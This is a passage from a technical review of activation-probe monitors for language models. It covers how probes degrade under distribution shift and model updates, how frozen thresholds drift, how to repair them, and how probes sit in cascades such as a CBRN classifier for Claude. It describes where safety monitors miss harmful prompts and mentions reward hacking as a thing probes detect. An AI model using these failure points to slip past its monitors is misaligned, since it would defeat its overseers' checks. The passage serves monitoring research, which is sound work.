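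|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe was slightly better than the output probability when it was trained on data from the same dataset, and clearly worse otherwise. On Gemma, the output probability scored 0.64, while the probe fell from 0.58 to between 0.11 and 0.35. The researchers tested ten other methods, and only one beat the output probability on short answers under a shift. That method, a hybrid that already uses the output probability, scored 0.59 against 0.57 in one setting on Llama. On long answers, the output probability carried no useful information, and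 the probes carried little after a shift.

Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset could do well, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relation between the two had changed, as in the example with legal questions.

A probe's apparent loss of accuracy also depends on how researchers decide which answers are right. The main results use AlignScore, a model that rates how factually consistent an answer is with a reference answer. When trained on several datasets for a different task, the Llama probe kept 56% of its original score on short answers under AlignScore and 71% when a language model judged correctness. On long answers, when trained on a mix of other datasets, it kept 9% under AlignScore and 42% under the language-model judge.

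Changing the definition of correctness between training and testing can hurt a probe more than changing the task. On a set of long medical answers, a probe trained on the language-model judge's labels scored −0.08 against AlignScore, even though its training data came from the same dataset. One of the researchers also compared pairs of answers by hand. Both scoring methods agreed closely with the researcher's preferences on short questions (0.80 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on news summaries (0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for the language-model judge). The check covered only 50 pairs per dataset, but it suggests that some of the probes' apparent failure on long answers comes from poor measurement.

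A probe can continue to outperform output probabilities when only the surface of the task changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up which details in its prompt belong together. The researchers trained each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. Under each change, the probe outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models, by 0.100 on average. With two changes at once, it did better on five of the six.

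### Judging code in a new language

Programming offers a cleaner test, because running a program on test cases gives a fairly objective label. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs per problem and judge each one with a single yes or no. The researchers then tried to predict whether the program was correct and, separately, whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These can differ, since a model that rejects an incorrect program has given a correct verdict.

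The team tested two shifts. In the first, they trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on programs in another, with new problems. In the second, they switched between LiveCodeBench, which has competition-style problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries.

They compared an ordinary linear probe with one based on an intervention. For the second, they learned six directions at right angles to one another, the columns of a matrix $R$. They took the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ from two judgements and replaced the part of $h_b$ that lies along those directions:

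$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + R R^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

Training adjusted $R$ until this change gave the first judgement the same verdict as the second. A linear probe then took only the six numbers $R^\top h$ as input. The table shows the AUROC when the programming language stayed the same and when it changed. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its yes or no answer.

| Target | Signal | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
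|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict is correct | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Verdict is correct | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Verdict is correct | Six-direction probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Program is correct | Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Program is correct | Ordinary probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Program is correct | Six-direction probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

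The ordinary probe's score fell by about 0.09 to 0.17 in a new language, while confidence's score hardly changed. For verdicts, the probes still did better than confidence because confidence was so weak to begin with. For programs, Qwen's probes kept a lead of about 0.04 to 0.05 over confidence, but gpt-oss's probes no longer had a lead.

The probes did even worse when the benchmark changed. A probe for Qwen's verdicts scored 0.699 on LiveCodeBench, where it was trained, but 0.480 on BigCodeBench, where confidence scored 0.552. A probe trained on BigCodeBench fell from 0.639 there to 0.516 on LiveCodeBench, where confidence scored 0.669. On gpt-oss, the probe trained on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.829 to 0.478. The scores on the new benchmark were all close to chance, which a developer who had tested each probe only on its training benchmark would not have expected.

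Probes for program correctness transferred better between benchmarks, largely because they had learned which problems were hard. When Campos and colleagues gave a probe Qwen's activations from before the model had written any code, it scored 0.891 in familiar languages, about the same as one with access to the finished program (0.886). In unfamiliar languages, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 when ranking programs written for the same problem. These readouts can help a developer decide which problems need more testing, but they are poor at choosing the best of ten attempts.

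The six-direction probe helps test whether a readout is more robust when it uses information that affects the model's output. For Qwen's verdicts under language shift, it beat the best method without interventions by 0.042 on average. Six random directions did much worse, so the advantage did not come from using few directions. But the probe had no such advantage for program correctness or on gpt-oss. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the six numbers almost always changed the verdict, yet a probe on them did no better than one on random directions. So even if a direction controls a verdict, it may not help predict whether the verdict is right.

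Letting gpt-oss reason before judging raised the AUROC of its yes probability from 0.68 to 0.73 on 498 programs. The reasoning took a median of 1,101 tokens per program. The 0.73 is higher than the ordinary probe's 0.693 in a new language, although the two figures come from different sets of programs.

### High-stakes conversations

The best results under shift come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. They trained only on synthetic data. GPT-4o generated pairs of similar situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and about 8,000 messages that varied in language, tone, length and style. They removed ambiguous messages and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label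 from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The paper tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, red-teaming prompts and chats with an assistant. Five of the six were natural text. The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916. The same Llama model did better when prompted to classify the text, although the paper gives two different averages for it, 0.929 and 0.970. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. Prompting a model to read the text was therefore again more accurate than using a probe, but this probe lost much less accuracy than the probes for correct answers did, and it took far less compute to run than the language models.

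The test was easier than real traffic in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to predict GPT-4o's labels rather than actual stakes. The researchers also left out cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. In manual checks, people's judgments agreed well with the labels. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probe, which suggests that the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words. Single words could still mislead it, though. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". On a dataset of posts about mental health, the probe did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers don't know why.

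### Why some probes transfer better

The task is probably part of the reason. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends mostly on its subject, which the model must represent in any setting to reply sensibly. The correctness of an answer depends on facts outside the text, and the signs of a mistake in a trivia answer may have little in common with those in a summary. Cyber-attack prompts fall in between, because they share much of their subject with legitimate security work.

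Varied training data also helps. With the amount of data held constant, Stacey and colleagues' Llama probe scored 0.46 after training on a mix of other datasets but 0.26 after training on a single dataset from the same task. When all the data came from a different task, training on several datasets was hardly better than training on one (0.35 against 0.32). Variety seems to help most when some of the data resembles the new inputs.

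A probe can also fail if the source of an example reveals its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which tests on new prompts from familiar datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so a probe could do well by recognising a dataset's style. The problem also affected datasets with both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets are only part of the explanation. McKenzie and colleagues had reduced this risk by generating their high-stakes and low-stakes examples in similar pairs.

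At matched false-positive rates, Fomin's probes still caught more indirect attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document, and more attacks on agents than two dedicated safety classifiers and a prompted Llama model did. The two safety classifiers were at a disadvantage on agent attacks because they accept only text and could not take the descriptions of an agent's tools.

The third difference is how a probe combines its token scores. Using the highest-scoring passage suited the long Gemini prompts. In the high-stakes data, the label often depended on the whole conversation, so attention-weighted and plain averages worked best. Stacey and colleagues found that averaging over an answer's tokens and reading only the last token worked almost equally well on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but on a different task the average scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09. Layer choice also mattered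 more on a different task. On short answers from Llama, a last-layer probe fell from 0.54 to −0.14 after training on several datasets from a different task, while the middle-layer probe fell from 0.63 to 0.35.

These studies differ in models, measures and amounts of training data as well, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

### Preparing for new inputs

The first step is to measure the problem before release, which a developer can do by holding out whole sources of data, as Fomin did, instead of random examples from every source. The developer can also use the held-out sources to choose a layer or a combining rule, since results on familiar sources often don't show which choice will work on new ones.

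When a probe does badly on a held-out source, the most direct remedy is to train it on labelled examples from the new setting. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probe on examples from the test datasets' development data. As few as 32 examples improved it, and with more it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on both the synthetic data and the new examples did better than probes trained only on the new examples, even when there were 256 of these. General-purpose corrections have worked less well. Fomin tried adversarial training, removing the directions that identify a dataset, reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, and none closed the gap.

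Another option is to rely on the probe only where the input looks familiar. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each new activation lay from the centre of the training data. If $R$ is the share of training examples that lie closer to the centre, their method gives the output probability a weight of

$$w = \min(R + 0.5,\; 1)$$

and gives the probe the rest. An input with $R$ = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from the output probability and 30% from the probe. Once $R$ reaches 0.5, the method ignores the probe.

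On short answers from Llama, this combination scored 0.66 on familiar data, better than either part alone, and under a shift it never fell below 0.57, the output probability's own score. On long answers, where the output probability was useless, the combination lowered the score on familiar data from 0.32 to 0.20. A fallback therefore helps only if it works on the task in question. The method also ranks each score against the rest of the test set, so a live program would need a stored set of scores for comparison.

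Sometimes only the threshold needs to change. McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly underestimated the stakes on outside data, so a threshold set on the synthetic examples could miss too many high-stakes cases even where the probes ranked examples well. If nearly all of a program's traffic is harmless, the developer can control false alarms without labels by choosing a threshold that only 1% of recent messages exceed. Checking for missed cases still requires labelled examples from current traffic. With 50 target cases, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about eight points.

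## When the underlying model is updated

After a developer switches to a new language model, a schema still specifies the output, but nothing similar fixes what the activations mean. In most current transformers, a developer could rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would produce exactly the same text. A probe trained before the rotation would read the wrong directions.

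Separately trained models differ in their coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, so the probes ran without error, but they did no better than chance on trivia and safety tasks. An update is less drastic because training starts from the old weights. How well a readout works afterward depends on the kind of update and on what the developer measures.

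### Quantisation and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested linear probes on instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes on the original models, froze them and ran them on updated versions.

Five of the twelve kinds of update used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Three added a LoRA adapter, three merged the same adapters into the weights, and one, QLoRA, trained an adapter on a quantised model. There were 2,520 test cells, each a combination of model, probe, update, layer and training run, with six layers and five runs per probe. In the table, a large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe is unusable if its AUROC is below 0.70 after the update.

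| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

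Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the model is served. A company that runs one model with a separate adapter for each customer therefore has to check each adapter as a separate version of the model.

The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations those probes read. Duan also suggests that such a narrow property may lie along directions that fine-tuning moves easily.

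In most cases the updated activations still contained the information the probes needed. Probes that Duan retrained on these activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment takes less work and needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix $A$ that turns each new activation $h'$ into an approximation of the old one, $h$. The old probe then scores $Ah'$ instead of $h'$.

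Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and it repaired the other 111. The test was lenient, since a repair counted as a success if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, but typical results were much better than that. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment brought them back to about 0.86, the same as before the update.

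### When the threshold fails

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but a program acts on whether the probe's score crosses a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) therefore tested probes together with their thresholds in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to a newer version of the model. They ran 18 of these tests on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

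In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would get 1,512 false alarms instead of 101. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other test showed a larger change in either direction.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the false-positive rate becomes

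$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - 1.30) = 1 - \Phi(1.03) \approx 0.15$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The AUROC stays the same, because a harmful prompt that scored above a harmless one still does.

Suppose also that harmful prompts score two standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. The AUROC is then 0.92 both before and after the update, but the share of harmful prompts caught rises from 37% to 83%. The real case was similar, with an AUROC of about 0.91 to 0.92 and a detection rate that rose from 40% to 79%. If the scores had moved down by 1.3 standard deviations instead, the probe would raise almost no false alarms but would catch only 5% of harmful prompts.

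The table shows seven of the 18 tests. The first four use one set of prompts and the last three use another, so the detection rates are comparable only within each group.

| Update | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
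| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

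The multiples are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is 17.4 rather than 15.12 / 1.01 ≈ 15. The last row is the most worrying because detection fell by half and the only visible sign would have been fewer alarms. It was the only such case among the 18, so it doesn't show how common this failure is.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 tests that started from a base model, but in only 2 of 9 tests in a second group, where nearly all started from an already tuned model. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also reports that, on OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy changed most at the first step, from the base model to supervised fine-tuning.

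A developer can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data for 25 steps, and the false-positive rate at the worst layer rose to 21 times its target. After 25 steps on general instructions, it was 1.6 times the target. Longer training did not increase the damage. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### The limits of AUROC-based checks and repairs

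By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 frozen probes was stale. Shire and Kim also ran the first group's tests at many other layers, where a rule based on Duan's criteria detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Duan's result that quantisation does little harm therefore applies to ranking, since Duan did not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Varshney (2026) points out in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* that some quantisation methods add fixed offsets, which could shift all the scores together.

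The two studies also differ on how much fine-tuning affects ranking. Duan's LoRA updates lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037, while Shire and Kim's lowered it by about 0.009. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, since the studies used different models, data and amounts of training. The choice of layer may have contributed, because Duan counted all six layers, including poor ones, while Shire and Kim's figure comes from the layer that had worked best before the update.

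Realignment can preserve a probe's ranking of inputs, which is all that AUROC measures, without keeping the false-positive rate on target. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix $A$ in 27 tests, nine of them on models they had fine-tuned themselves. Both methods preserved the ranking. But with ridge regression, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a method that allows only rotations, it was off by that much in 13. Some of these updates had hardly changed the false-positive rate before realignment, so realignment can make a working threshold worse, and a developer who realigns a probe still has to check the threshold.

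Resetting the threshold is simpler. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. It does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row of the table, detection was 40% before the update, 79% after it, and 35% after the reset. The rise to 79% occurred only because the old threshold flagged far too many prompts.

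Resetting the threshold also can't repair a probe whose signal has weakened. Varshney used artificial scores to compare this problem with a shift in the scores. Shifting all the scores lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing the AUROC, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss from a large shift. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17–37% of the loss.

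### Readouts designed to outlast a model

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the dependence on coordinates altogether. They chose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and described each new input by its angle to every anchor. For an input $x$ and anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$,

$$R(x) = \big[s(x, a_1), \dots, s(x, a_k)\big], \qquad s(x, a) = \arccos\frac{g(x)^\top g(a)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a)\rVert}$$

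where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector. Rotating a model's vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged, and every model produces $k$ numbers whatever its size. A probe trained on these numbers in one model can therefore run on another, once the new model has processed the anchors. This requires no labels from the new model.

The table shows the AUROC of ordinary and anchored probes. For the last column, the researchers took the probe that had transferred best among the other models and applied it to a model for which they had no labels.

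| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Right answer, MMLU (two options) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

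On mathematics, the transferred probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target model's own labels. But it failed on GPT-OSS-20B, where its AUROC was 0.524, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model. Users would need labelled cases to detect such a failure from the transferred probe's scores. The losses from transfer are also larger at low false-positive rates. At a rate of 10%, the transferred probe identified 39% of the correct maths solutions, while the same-model anchored probe identified 49%.

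Anchored probes also degraded less when the same model was updated. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes and by at most 0.012 for anchored ones. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell by 0.080 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.033 to 0.042 for anchored ones. These tests did not measure false-positive rates at a frozen threshold, so anchoring may not solve that problem.

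Another approach is to train a probe on a base model and reuse it on models built from that base model. Wu and colleagues' tool vectors, which worked in both base and tuned models, suggest that tuning keeps much of the base model's structure. Tsatsos (2026) tested this approach in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, one tuned for chat and one distilled, meaning fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model.

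When the probes were reused without changes, their AUROC on the successors was between 0.011 lower and 0.027 higher than on the base models. Probes trained on the successors did slightly better than the reused ones, by 0.006 to 0.033. The same updates rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°.

After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two classes remains along the old direction, which is 87% at 30°. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes on the distilled models kept more of the separation than this estimate, 88–98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

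The threshold was less stable here as well. At the default setting, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones. *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper from October 2026 that Shire and Kim summarise, found the same pattern on two other model families, where the rankings were preserved but the thresholds drifted.

Probes may carry over to an updated model partly because they rely on the wording of the prompt, which the update doesn't change. On an independent set of prompts, Tsatsos's probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC only 0.03 higher than that of a classifier given only the text. When the gap is that small, the text classifier is probably the better choice, because it never needs to be adapted to a new model.

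### A maintenance routine

The first step is to tie each readout to one exact version of the model. The record for each readout should include the model's weights, any adapter, the quantisation method and the prompt template, along with the probe's layer, token positions, combining rule and threshold. The template matters because a release can change what the model receives, as when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added a default system message that its predecessor did not have. If any of these items changes, the program should block the readout until someone has tested it.

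Comparing the two models' activations is not an adequate test. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity, on which 1 means identical, never fell below 0.993 at any layer Shire and Kim tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled. Cosines between directions can mislead in the same way, because each direction is only an estimate. Varshney gives the cosine to expect between two estimates from separate halves of the same data, with no update at all:

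$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples per class, $d$ is the number of entries in an activation, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations. In Varshney's test with 89 prompts per class, the expected cosine was 0.982, so a cosine of 0.98 after an update would not indicate a change. Tsatsos also found that the angle of rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

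The developer should instead run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many reach the threshold. Across the layers and updates in Shire and Kim's first group, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and gave a false warning in 11% of the others. Larger sets give more precise estimates. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a random sample of 1,000 harmless prompts will normally produce 4 to 17 flags. A sample of 5,000 will normally produce about 36 to 64, or 0.7% to 1.3%.

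These prompts should resemble the program's real harmless traffic, and nobody outside the team should be able to alter them. Recent unlabelled traffic is a risky substitute because some of it is harmful, and the harmful share can change. When that share rose from 1% to 5% between the samples taken before and after an update, a method that reset the threshold from live traffic caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts.

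It also helps to keep a separate set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. When Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by only a sixth on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on those that sound alarming.

If the count is off target, the developer can reset the threshold on the same harmless prompts. Either way, the next step is to measure detection on stored labelled examples of what the probe is meant to catch. These don't need new labels unless the labels depend on the model's own behaviour. For example, if the probe predicts whether the model's answer is right, someone has to label the new model's answers.

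If detection is still too low at the correct false-positive rate, the probe's ranking has got worse and it needs retraining. A developer without enough labels can try realignment first and then reset the threshold again. For a team with many probes, Duan's work suggests starting with fine-tuned models and turning to quantised ones later, after a quicker check.

The probe also needs retraining if the update used its score as a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The labelled test set has to come from the updated model's behaviour, because old examples can't show whether the unwanted behaviour has stopped.

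## What this means for monitoring AI systems

Monitors often look for rare events, which limits how useful a readout is on its own. Suppose that 100 of a million prompts are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of cases are harmful, the readout catches a share $d$ of those, and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

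$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Catching more harmful prompts would hardly help, because even if the probe caught all 100, only 1% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true at 90% detection, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one harmless prompt in 11,000. A rate that low is hard to measure. If a test on $n$ harmless prompts produces no false alarms, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$, so showing a rate below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

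The problem disappears when the target is common, as reward hacking can be. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50–96% of runs by three open models on three agent benchmarks. At a rate of 50%, 99% of the alarms from a probe with the error rates above would be correct. Error rates that are low enough for stopping a training run can therefore be far too high for blocking users.

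### Selecting cases for a second check

The 10,089 flagged prompts in the illustration are about 1% of the total but include 90% of the harmful ones, so a slower, more accurate check can be limited to them. Suppose a language model reviews every flagged prompt, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 0.5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones. If the same model reviewed all million prompts, it would catch 95 harmful ones but raise about 5,000 false alarms and use roughly 100 times as much compute.

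This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the probe flags a harmless prompt, such as a question from a security course, the language model may well flag it too. If the language model confirms 20% of the harmless prompts that the probe flags, instead of 0.5%, about 2,000 false alarms remain.

The probe also limits how much the system can catch, because the ten harmful prompts it missed never reach the language model. A developer should therefore set the probe's threshold lower than if it were used alone, and rely on the second check to remove the extra false alarms.

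Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost of such a system as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs per case of the first and second checks, and $f$ is the share of harmless cases that the first check passes on. Harmful cases are too rare to affect the total. A probe's own cost is close to zero, so passing on 5% of cases costs about 5% as much as running the second check on everything. In their tests on prompts about biological weapons, using a probe as the first check cut the cost by more than a factor of ten with little loss of performance.

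Ordinary AUROC is a poor guide to choosing a first check because it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the average. The researchers used a version that covers rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as rates from 1% to 10%.

### Cascades with two thresholds

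A probe can also settle the clear cases at both ends. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for cyber-attack prompts, the probe decides alone when its score $s$ is very low or very high, and a prompted language model decides the rest:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's answer} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

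To choose the thresholds, a developer can start by sending every validation case to the language model, then move cases to the probe one at a time. The probe clears the cases with the lowest scores and flags those with the highest. Each case moved saves a call to the language model and changes the total error by the probe's error minus the model's error on that case. This change doesn't depend on how many cases have been moved from the other end, so at each step the developer can take the next case from whichever end gives the lower total error.

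Letting the probe decide some cases instead of the language model can reduce the number of errors. Suppose the probe clears the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts and misses two attacks among them, while the language model would have made five mistakes on the same prompts. If all mistakes count equally, using the probe for these prompts results in three fewer errors and 1,000 fewer calls to the language model. The language model is still worth calling for prompts with middling scores, where the probe is unsure.

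In tests on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade that passed about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either Flash or their selected probe alone. The error rose again when cascades passed on more cases than the best one did. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the cascades they compared. They also plotted test error for every cascade, so the best one may look slightly better than it would on new data.

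The savings are clearer than the gain in accuracy. One cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, that cascade would pass about 2% of them to Flash. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs far more to check than a short one, so a developer estimating the cost needs to count the tokens passed on as well as the prompts. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second check than Flash at every cost level.

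### Activation monitors in use

Kramár and colleagues don't report error rates from live use of the probes in Gemini. Their study covers only what users send, so it doesn't show whether a probe could stop a reply partway through.

Anthropic's published system does monitor replies. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

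$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge a reply before it is finished. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers avoided this with a weighted loss:

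$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y,\ \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\bar z_u}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the average token score over the 16 tokens ending at $t$, $y$ is the label of the exchange, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the standard penalty for a wrong probability. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores +4, each position in the passage gets nearly 3,000 times as much weight as one in the opening, so the opening hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm. During deployment, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number.

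On attacks recorded in earlier tests, a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% succeed, almost matching the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked attacks less similarly than the two language-model classifiers did, which suggests that the probe's mistakes are more independent. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each classifier, but equal weights did almost as well.

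They compared four systems in all. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
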